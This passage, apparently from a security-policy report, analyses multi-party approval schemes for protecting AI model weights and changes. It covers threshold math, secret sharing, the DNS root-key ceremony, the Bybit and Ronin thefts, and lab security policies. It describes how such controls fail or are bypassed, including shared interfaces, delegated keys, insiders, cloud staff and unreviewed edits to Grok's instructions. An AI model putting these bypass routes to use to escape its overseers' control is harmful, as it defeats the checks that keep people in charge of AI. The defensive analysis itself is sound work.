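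With a 5% chance of common control, adding keyholders can't get the risk below 5%, however honest they would be if left alone. Requiring 4 of 5 approvals instead of 3 lowers the risk only from 0.058 to 0.050. Keeping 3-of-5 and reducing the chance of common control to 1% lowers it to 0.018. An organization should therefore usually spend money on making its keyholders more independent before it spends money on adding more of them. China's nuclear arrangement, in which one leader headed both of the committees that had to agree, is the limiting case, where s is 1 and the second approval adds nothing.

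Keyholders can be under common control even if they have different bosses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision procedures. Forethought imagines an army whose officers nearly all take advice from the same AI system, so that whoever controls it can have every copy recommend supporting a coup. If five keyholders each asked that system whether to approve a request, they would provide little more protection than one keyholder. Buying from five suppliers wouldn't help much if all five had built their products on the same company's model.

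Approvers can also become unavailable at the same time. If there is a 1% chance that a network failure cuts off everyone at once, the probability that a 3-of-5 rule blocks an act because too few approvers are available rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011. An attacker who only wanted to stop an act would target the network rather than the approvers.

### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz study the same trade-off in organizations that must accept or reject projects. They assume that everyone wants the organization to do well but that individuals make mistakes. Each person approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. Rejecting a good project is a Type I error, and accepting a bad one is a Type II error. Their formula for the probability that a committee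 accepts a project is the binomial sum above, with p₁ or p₂ in place of c.

They compare three ways of organizing the decision. In a committee, every member examines every project, and a project goes ahead if at least k members approve. In a hierarchy, a project starts at the bottom and moves up only if the level below approves, so every level must approve it. In a *polyarchy*, any one unit's approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can go to the next.

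In this model, a chain of approvals and a committee that must be unanimous make the same decisions, but the chain needs fewer reviews. Suppose five people each approve 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. In a committee, all five review every request. A chain stops at the first refusal, so a bad request gets 1.1 reviews on average and a good one gets 4.1. The chain takes longer, though, because each person waits for the one before. A company could reasonably use a chain for training runs that it plans months ahead and a committee for anything urgent.

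Sah and Stiglitz also work out the best threshold for a committee of a given size. It depends on a ratio, β:

β = (share of bad requests × loss from approving one) ÷ (share of good requests × gain from approving one)

When β is 1 and people are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best. As bad requests become more common or more harmful, the best threshold rises. For the five people just described, the condition makes 3-of-5 best when β is between 1/9 and 9, 4-of-5 best when it is between 9 and 729, and unanimity best above 729.

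If one request in a hundred is bad, β passes 9 when a wrongful approval does about 890 times as much harm as a rightful one does good, and passes 729 when that ratio is about 72,000. The ratio might be below 890 for letting a researcher use a weak, unrestricted model for an afternoon. It could easily exceed 72,000 for giving one person an unmonitored copy of the strongest model in the world. An organization therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for everything. Forethought reaches the same view less formally when it proposes more signatures for projects that use more computing power.

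Committees can also consist of smaller committees. The American missile squadron roughly works this way. Two of five crews must vote to launch, and each crew's vote needs both its officers. With the illustrative figures above, and without the airborne command post, the squadron would launch wrongly with probability 0.001 and fail to launch with probability 0.0004. Both probabilities are lower than for 3-of-5, but the arrangement takes ten people. Sah and Stiglitz note that in any given situation, some complex arrangement can do at least as well as a simple one. They suspect that simple arrangements remain in use because they work better when the situation changes.

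In theory, if the required fraction of approvals, k/n, lies between p₂ and p₁, a large enough committee almost always decides correctly. Sah (1991) points out that perfect reliability would take infinitely many components, and therefore infinite cost. The result also depends on the keyholders' errors being independent, so for AI a shortage of independent people would limit the committee's size before cost did.

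Their results don't support tight control in general. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favor polyarchies over hierarchies to be the more plausible ones. That makes sense for an economy, where a bad investment loses a limited sum and a second investor may fund a good idea that the first turned down, but much less sense for an act that could end the competition itself.

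### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy, in which any member can act alone, can arise without anyone designing it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider such a group, whose members all want what is best for everyone but estimate an action's value with some error. A harmful action still happens if the most optimistic member overestimates its value enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

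In their model each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probability p that a given person wrongly judges the act beneficial is about 0.16. If any one of four people can act alone, the chance of a harmful act is about 50%, even though nobody is corrupt and their estimates are right on average. The problem is worse when the act is irreversible, because nobody can correct the mistake.

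Model weights fit this description well. If four companies hold equally dangerous models and each decides alone whether to publish the weights, the most optimistic company decides for all of them. Joint approval inside each company would help even without an agreement between the companies. If three of five keyholders had to approve, each with the same 0.16 chance of misjudging, a company would wrongly publish with probability 0.03, and at least one of the four would do so with probability 0.12. These figures again assume that keyholders err independently, which colleagues who share an office and a business plan will not do.

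The unilateralist's curse is a reason to want few independent decision-makers for acts like publishing dangerous weights, which do harm if even one party does them. Forethought is concerned instead with exclusive access to the best systems, and wants several AI developers so that no single party has it. Multi-party authorization inside each of several companies partly addresses both concerns, since it makes each company less likely to err without merging them.

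Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group turns down too many good ideas. They illustrate this with the god Baldr, who stayed in the underworld because his release required everything in the world to weep for him and one giantess did not.

The working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proposes a *principle of conformity*. When several people can each act or block alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the resulting bias. They might defer to a vote, a law or an institution even while disagreeing with it, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The paper shows that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though it would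 leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. A k-of-n lock also removes the bias, but it doesn't rely on anyone's restraint and it draws on more than one person's judgement.

Conformity can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without society's consent have often done good, and stresses that its opponents admit history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair warning for anyone deciding which acts should need joint approval. An employee who reports a secret project to a regulator is acting unilaterally, and so is an engineer who halts a suspicious training run. Requiring joint approval for either act would help plotters avoid being exposed or stopped.

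Starting and stopping a run should require different numbers of approvals. Several people might have to approve a run, while any one of them could pause it. If each of five people had an independent 5% chance of pausing a sound run by mistake, at least one would do so about 23% of the time. That is acceptable if a pause delays the run by a day and the others can vote to resume, but not if it ruins months of work.

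### What the formulas leave out

One keyholder may approve another's project in return for approval of her own, and both projects may then go ahead even though neither has two people who believe in it. The formulas treat each request separately, so they can't account for such trades.

They also treat refusal as an error or an absence, but it may be a tactic. Bostrom and colleagues mention the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of whom can veto a resolution. Some vetoes express an honest view of the common good and others a national interest, but it's hard to tell them apart because governments usually claim to be serving the common good. If a government and an AI company each had to approve a deployment, either could hold out for something unrelated, such as a contract or a change in the law. A lower threshold reduces this power. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example,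 a holdout would need two allies to block the deployment.

Sah and Stiglitz do consider strategic voting, but they assume that all members want the same outcome. Under that assumption, if each member approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time (and at least one of those rates is not exactly half), each does best to vote on his or her own information, whatever the others do. The assumption fails when one member wants a coup and another wants to prevent it, because they would disagree even with perfect information.

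The model also reduces each person's opinion to a yes or a no, with no discussion beforehand. Real keyholders can show each other evidence, which may correct a mistake or spread it. They may also stop checking because they expect someone else to have checked. Suppose the second person in a 2-of-2 arrangement copies the first person's decision half the time and judges independently the other half. With the earlier figure of 0.1 for each person, the probability of wrongful approval rises from 0.01 to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.055. The second person then reduces the risk by only half as much as a fully independent one would.

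## Splitting a key so that no one person has it

An organization that has settled on 3-of-5 needs a lock that any three of the five keyholders can open but no two can. Padlocks could do this, but a group can need an impractical number of them. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five scientists must be shut out by at least one lock that each of the other six can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

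Shamir's method, secret sharing, uses arithmetic instead of physical locks. It turns a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file, into n shares. Anyone with k of the shares can recover the secret, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

### A secret hidden in a line

Two points fix a straight line, but a single point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of Ann, Bob and Carol should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, here 5, and writes down the line

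f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that the count starts again at 0 after 16, as on a clock with 17 hours. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each person gets the value at another point:

- Ann, at x = 1, gets 7 + 5 = 12.
- Bob, at x = 2, gets 7 + 10 = 17, which is 0 on this clock.
- Carol, at x = 3, gets 7 + 15 = 22, which is 5.

If Ann and Carol meet, they know the line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3. On the clock, that is 10 hours forward in two equal steps, so the slope is 5. One step back from Ann's 12 gives 7.

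From her own share, Ann knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 12. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if the secret were 16, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share. But if the person choosing the slope had ruled out 0, Ann would know that the secret wasn't 12. If they had used ordinary positive numbers instead of the clock, she would know that it was less than 12.

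A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree. A real secret would also come from a far larger range of numbers, since anyone can try all 17 possibilities.

No computer, however fast, can help Ann, because the information isn't in her share. But the encryption and signatures used with a shared key are safe only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. A thief who can break the encryption on a company's file doesn't need the shares, even if the company split the key perfectly.

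The basic scheme also gives no warning of a false share. If Carol said 6 instead of 5, she and Ann would calculate a secret of 15 and have no reason to doubt it. Bob's share would expose the problem, because the three points would no longer lie on one line.

The shares also don't have to be divided equally. Shamir describes a company that requires three shares to sign a cheque. Each executive has one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so any three executives can sign together and the president can sign alone. Such a company could truthfully tell a regulator that it uses a threshold of three, even though its president needs nobody else's approval. Anyone judging a k-of-n lock should therefore ask how many shares each person has.

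### Using the key without putting it together

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but somebody eventually has to use the key. In Shamir's example of a company, executives insert magnetic cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. He points out that the device contains no secret between uses, so nobody has to guard it against inspection. But it briefly holds the whole key during each use, so someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign cheques without the executives from then on.

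A threshold signature avoids that moment. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In Schnorr signatures, a common type, the signer multiplies the private key by a number that depends on the message. Ann and Carol can do this without revealing their shares to each other. For these two, the key always equals 10 times Ann's share plus 8 times Carol's, modulo 17. Here that is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17. Suppose the message's number is 4. Ann computes 4 × 10 × 12, which is 4 modulo 17, and Carol computes 4 × 8 × 5, which is 7. They add the results to get 11, the same result that someone with the whole key would get from 4 × 7.

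In this simplified example, anyone could find the key by dividing the 11 by the 4. To prevent this, a real signer adds a fresh random number to each signature, and the keyholders generate that number jointly too.

Whoever chose the line still knew the secret. Joint key generation removes that role. Ann picks 2 + x, Bob picks 4 + 3x and Carol picks 1 + x. Each works out their own line's value at every person's point and sends the other two theirs. Ann adds 3, 7 and 2 to get 12. Bob and Carol do the same and get 0 and 5. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 5x, but this time nobody has ever known the secret, 7.

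Protocols for doing this safely among people who might cheat are easy to get wrong. According to an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), one of the few published descriptions of joint key generation for elections was insecure.

Shares can also leak one at a time over several years. Shamir proposed drawing a new line through the same secret. If the keyholders jointly add 3x to the old line, it becomes 7 + 8x and their shares become 15, 6 and 14. A thief with Ann's old 12 and Carol's new 14 would calculate the wrong secret, 11. The thief has to collect enough shares between one renewal and the next. Renewal works only if everyone destroys their old shares.

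A simpler alternative is to have several people each sign with their own complete key and attach all the signatures. *Threshold Signatures in Elliptic Curves* (Hallam-Baker, 2021) notes that such multi-signatures, unlike a threshold signature, reveal who signed and in what role. This helps if someone later has to answer for a bad approval, so an organization that uses threshold signatures should keep a separate record of who took part.

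Keyholders can also decrypt a file jointly, but the whole decrypted file still ends up on some machine, which is a serious problem when the file contains model weights.

### What NIST has and has not settled

The United States has no official standard for threshold schemes yet. NIST lists only reports, a draft, a bulletin and a call for submissions on the subject. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask teams for specifications, open-source code and performance measurements. The call covers signing, encryption, key generation and several more experimental techniques.

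Teams had to present an outline before they could submit. According to NIST, they presented 60 outlines in three rounds, the last ending on 13 October 2026. The call set 19 October as the deadline for complete submissions, but NIST put off confirming a date until after the last round and still hadn't announced one in late November. It expects to publish a first report around 2027, so a company building a threshold lock today has to choose a scheme without NIST's guidance.

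Brandão and Peralta's call requires proof that a scheme protects the key even when some participants actively cheat, but it accepts schemes in which a cheating participant can halt the signing. Teams must discuss how to recover from stolen shares but need not build the mechanism. For signatures that NIST has already standardized, the threshold version must pass the ordinary check, so a chip that checks signatures before it runs a job would not need redesigning. But the check would not show whether five people had made the signature or one person had made it with an unsplit key. Outsiders have to get that assurance from the way the organization created the key.

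Signature schemes can also become obsolete. NIST plans by 2035 to stop allowing the standalone use of signatures and public-key encryption that a quantum computer could break. Three teams have outlined threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist such computers. A system meant to last should at least let its owners change the signature scheme.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

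The best public example of a jointly controlled key is the one at the top of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Anyone who could forge the system's answers could send people to false sites. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures to prevent this. ICANN, which coordinates the system, explains in *Inside the Room* that a key-signing key signs a zone-signing key, which signs the data in the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN uses the key-signing key about four times a year, in a ceremony.

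A month or two before the signing ceremony, Verisign, which is responsible for the zone-signing key, prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, a function within ICANN. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the attendees as staff from both organizations, external auditors, occasional guests and "trusted community representatives", who are independent experts from around the world.

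One of these representatives describes the job in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The representative observes the ceremony, checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags and watching the staff follow the procedure, and also brings a physical key to one of the inner boxes. Other people have the keys to the safes around those boxes, and the ceremony can't go ahead without a quorum. The signing takes place inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the signing key and uses it internally.

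IANA publishes the agenda, a recording of the live broadcast and the audit footage. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covers the ceremony of 12 August in El Segundo, California, where participants signed the zone-signing key for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two hardware modules. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), also from IANA, records the destruction of two others in April at the second site in Culpeper, Virginia. Retiring the modules in front of witnesses matters because an old one might still contain the key.

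This protection is older and cruder than a threshold signature. The module holds the whole key, so the ceremony divides only access to it. ICANN also runs the buildings, which makes it the administrator in this report's sense, and it could presumably break into its own safes. But it would have trouble hiding the break-in from outsiders who check the seals, and a layman can understand a broken seal more easily than a flaw in a cryptographic protocol.

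Even with this preparation, ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a keyholder writes that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years in the role with no exceptions to the script. Observers see each exception, so a departure from the script need not be alarming, and it would be more suspicious if an organization reported none for a decade.

Replacing the key takes far longer than using it. In a timetable from DNS-OARC, an association of the system's operators, the new root key appears in January 2025 and takes over signing in October 2026, and the old key is revoked in January 2027. Computers all over the world have to trust the new key before anyone can retire the old one. The owners of a lock on AI chips would face the same delay if the chips had to recognize a particular public key.

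### The cryptographers who lost a key

In autumn 2025 the IACR, whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, held an election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts each ballot. Three trustees each had part of the decryption key, and all three were needed to count the votes, so that no two of them could collude to read individual ballots.

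Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third had lost his private key. In a notice that Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now obtain the result. IACR cancelled the election and scheduled another from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voters (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). The trustee resigned, and IACR promised clearer written procedures and a 2-of-3 threshold.

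That threshold would have saved the count, but it gives up the original aim, since any two trustees can now collude. One reader pointed this out in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and another recommended 3-of-5. The previous section's illustrative figures, 5% for a missing keyholder (here, a lost key) and 10% for a corrupt one, favor 3-of-5. Under 3-of-3, a lost key stops the count about 14% of the time, and all three trustees are corrupt once in a thousand elections. Under 2-of-3, failed counts are rare, but the chance of having enough corrupt trustees to cheat is 28 times as high. Using 3-of-5 requires two more volunteers, but the count fails only about once in 860 elections, and cheating still takes three people.

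IACR could rerun its election, so the mistake delayed the result by only a few weeks. If a company encrypted its only copy of a model and lost too many shares of the key, it would have to train the model again. Backup copies of each share would help, but Shamir warns that every extra copy is another that someone could steal.

### What the Bybit signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, meaning one normally kept offline. At least three people had to sign to move money out. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer, and thieves took more than $1.4 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

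*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) found that the attackers had altered what the signers saw, leading them to authorize something else unknowingly. The attackers didn't have to steal the signers' keys or persuade them to join a plot. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. He was the last to sign, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The signers had actually approved a change to the wallet's software that gave the attackers control of it.

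The weak point was the interface Bybit's signers used, which came from an outside supplier called Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes the findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and inserted code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers.

Bybit's signers each had a separate key and none of them was corrupt, but they all relied on the same interface, so the request was in effect judged only once. In the terms of the previous section, the signers were under common control. A fourth or fifth signer who looked at the same false display would probably have signed too. It would have helped if one signer had checked the transaction on equipment from a different supplier that worked out the transaction's effect directly from the data awaiting signature.

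The same thing could happen to someone approving a change to an AI model. The screen might describe a minor update while the signature covered a different file. A partial remedy is to identify each file by its hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Each keyholder could calculate the hash on a separate machine and compare it with the one in the request. If the hashes matched, that would prove the keyholders were all approving the same file, though not that the file was harmless.

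### Nine validators and one company

Sky Mavis makes the online game Axie Infinity and ran much of Ronin, a network where players traded. Moving cryptocurrency out of Ronin required signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that check transactions. On 23 March 2022, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the total at $600 million.

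Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators, so an intruder in its systems needed only one more. The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a group that supports the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help, and the DAO let the company sign on its behalf. The Block quotes the company as saying that the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers, who had got into Sky Mavis with a fake job advertisement, used that permission in March.

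On paper, the network required signatures from five of its nine validators. In practice, one company could produce all five, just like Shamir's president with his three shares. Neither the company nor the DAO seems to have intended this. It resulted from a temporary favour that saved work during a busy month, and most threshold schemes will probably weaken in a similar way.

Nobody was watching for misuse, either. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the company discovered the theft only after a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company later said it was returning users' money and planned to have 100 validators. More validators will help only if separate organizations run them and the threshold rises with their number.

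### A checklist for a split key

Anyone designing or inspecting a lock of this kind should be able to answer questions about five stages of a key's life.

- Generation: did the keyholders create the key jointly, so that nobody ever had all of it? If a single device made the key, outside witnesses should have watched and examined the device. There should be a public count of how many shares each person received.
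- Storage: who can use each share? The answer has to include assistants, system administrators, anyone with a backup and anyone acting under a delegation. If one employer or one computer account can reach k shares, the lock has a threshold of one.
- Display: how does each keyholder know what the signature will permit? At least some of them need equipment from different suppliers that reads the data itself, and they should refuse to sign anything that the equipment can't interpret.
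- Loss: how many shares can disappear before the key is useless? Keyholders should regularly prove that they still have theirs, since nobody notices a missing share until the day it is needed. They should also treat a lost share as a stolen one and renew the rest.
- Replacement: what happens when a keyholder leaves? The others can renew their shares, but if k former keyholders kept their old ones, they can still rebuild the key. When nobody can be sure the old shares are gone, the organization needs a new key. It also has to revoke the old one wherever machines accept it, and encrypt its files again. Copies that someone took beforehand will still open with the old key.

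## Guarding model weights and changes to a model

Anthropic and OpenAI require a second approval when a person wants direct access to a model's weights, and rely on other controls for the machines that run the model. An AI company uses its weights constantly, on thousands of machines and often in buildings that belong to other companies, so it can't hold a ceremony for each use. ICANN can do that for the internet's root key because it takes the key out of its safe only about four times a year.

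### What the companies do now

Anthropic has had such a rule since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security than its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the procedure. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a justification, and a second person has to authorize the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's main aim is to make it harder for a thief who takes over one employee's account to reach the weights.

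The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. This works because the files are so large. For example, a two-terabyte model would take more than two days to copy out at 10 megabytes a second, and over three weeks at one megabyte a second. Unlike a two-person rule, the limit slows two conspiring employees as much as it slows one, but whoever sets the limit can also raise it.

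Anthropic reviews changes more selectively. For code repositories that contain weights and security software, it requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a named team to own the most sensitive parts. Claude helps review routine changes.

Outsiders can't tell how many exceptions these rules have. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Its August 2026 risk report includes two-party approval as one of ten controls. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This is reasonable because a list of gaps would help thieves, but it prevents the public from judging how strict each rule is.

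OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the access controls on unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. An older post, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes AccessManager, the company's software for granting access. A language model suggests which role an employee needs, and people check the suggestion. Several people must then approve the request if the role's policy requires it, so whoever writes the policies decides where joint approval applies. OpenAI also requires several approvals for changes to its research infrastructure, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

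### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

Other commitments refer to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale has five levels, ranked by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations.

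According to an analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind has set its security standard for misuse risks at "Security Level 2+", which is Security Level 2 (SL2) plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

RAND also advised companies to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats that advice and warns that foreign states are recruiting insiders and placing workers in remote jobs under stolen identities. A company can keep its access list short and still use a two-person rule, because the person who approves a request doesn't need access to the weights. For example, it could give ten engineers access and require each to get approval from someone outside that group.

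The most detailed design for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. The design is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand expert staff, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed software could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights impractically slow even if every other defence failed.

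In this design, the draft calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations on protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five grades of vetting. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the "Red Zones", the hardened areas that contain the network's equipment. Anyone there without the top grade needs an escort. This is close to NIST's strict definition of two-person control, because colleagues both watch the work and approve it.

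The draft allows two ways to enforce dual authorization, and they differ greatly in strength. Split knowledge divides the cryptographic key, for example by secret sharing. A multi-party authorization workflow is software that waits for the required approvals before it grants access. The administrator of a workflow may be able to change the list of approvers or bypass the software. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to use workflows, judging by their published descriptions.

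The draft is version 0.1, and no company has to follow it. The SL5 Task Force, which developed it, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgments, they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group predicts that on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

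Under the draft, each organization would also choose which commands need two people, and its own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the protected buildings. A chief executive who can dismiss those officers could put pressure on both decisions.

### Employees, engineers and the chief executive

Anthropic doesn't promise that its two-party rule would stop the people who use it. Its security standard covers "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. The two-party rule governs the people who can request access. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the exclusion and says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than the company has made so far.

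The rule surely makes theft harder for a lone employee. But SL3 is supposed to include insiders, so a company that excludes its best-placed insiders from its security target may not have reached that level.

Executives are even harder to restrain, because they can overrule the people who run the controls. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

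Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One set of recommendations applies once AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use AI to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require an internal-use policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to keep employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

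The clause also covers the technical employees with the most privileged access, which is essential because they could remove a lock if the chief executive ordered them to. It is broader than a rule about copying weights because it covers what people inside the company do with the model.

But Anthropic does not commit to this unilaterally. The closest measure in its own plans is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders. Logs may expose a chief executive who breaks the rules if someone independent reads them, but they can't prevent the violation. Anthropic has also adopted some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

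*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the older policy Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the cautious company may fall behind and those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against a pause of several months, but a much weaker one against binding the chief executive. Dividing a company into compartments does slow research, but requiring a second person's approval before the chief executive uses an unmonitored model would barely slow it, whatever competitors did.

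### When another company owns the building

Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this probably broke the company's security promises. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk.

He started from the scaling policy of the time, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered a theft, he reasoned, staff could alter the access logs or redirect traffic to a machine they controlled. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could then extract the weights. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the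 risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and approval before a model is deployed.

In another reply, a commenter from Anthropic said that Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders, and that "insider" could include people at a cloud company. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood the word that way, and that this reading would expand the excluded group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. The commenter disputed the larger figure because they had meant only people authorized to access the weights, but they were unsure why the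 policy referred to access to "systems" instead.

Habryka's reading of the text is more natural. The theft itself seems unlikely, as he agreed, and one critic pointed out that it would almost certainly be a felony. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report repeats the disputed definition, so it is still unclear whether a cloud company's executive is an insider.

The location of the machines matters for joint approval. Two Anthropic employees can refuse each other's requests, but neither can stop a technician in a cloud company's building from opening a server. That company may be able to take the weights even though it has no authority over them.

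### Changing a model without copying it

Someone can misuse a model without taking its weights. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice disowned changes to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

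In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock.

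*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI among 11 developers whose safety policies cover the security of weights. Weight security could not have prevented the change to Grok, because the person who made it only needed to edit some text. Users noticed the change quickly because it was clumsy. But an instruction about whose orders to follow in a constitutional crisis might have no visible effect until the crisis came.

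Publishing Grok's instructions lets outsiders object to them, though readers can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. Review helps only if reviewers test what a change will do. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a software update rather than a rogue employee. The promised checks make it less likely that an employee will change Grok against the wishes of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, but they do little to stop him from ordering a change himself.

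A company can also weaken a model's safeguards without touching its weights or instructions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a failure in which, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block dangerous biological information were not running on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

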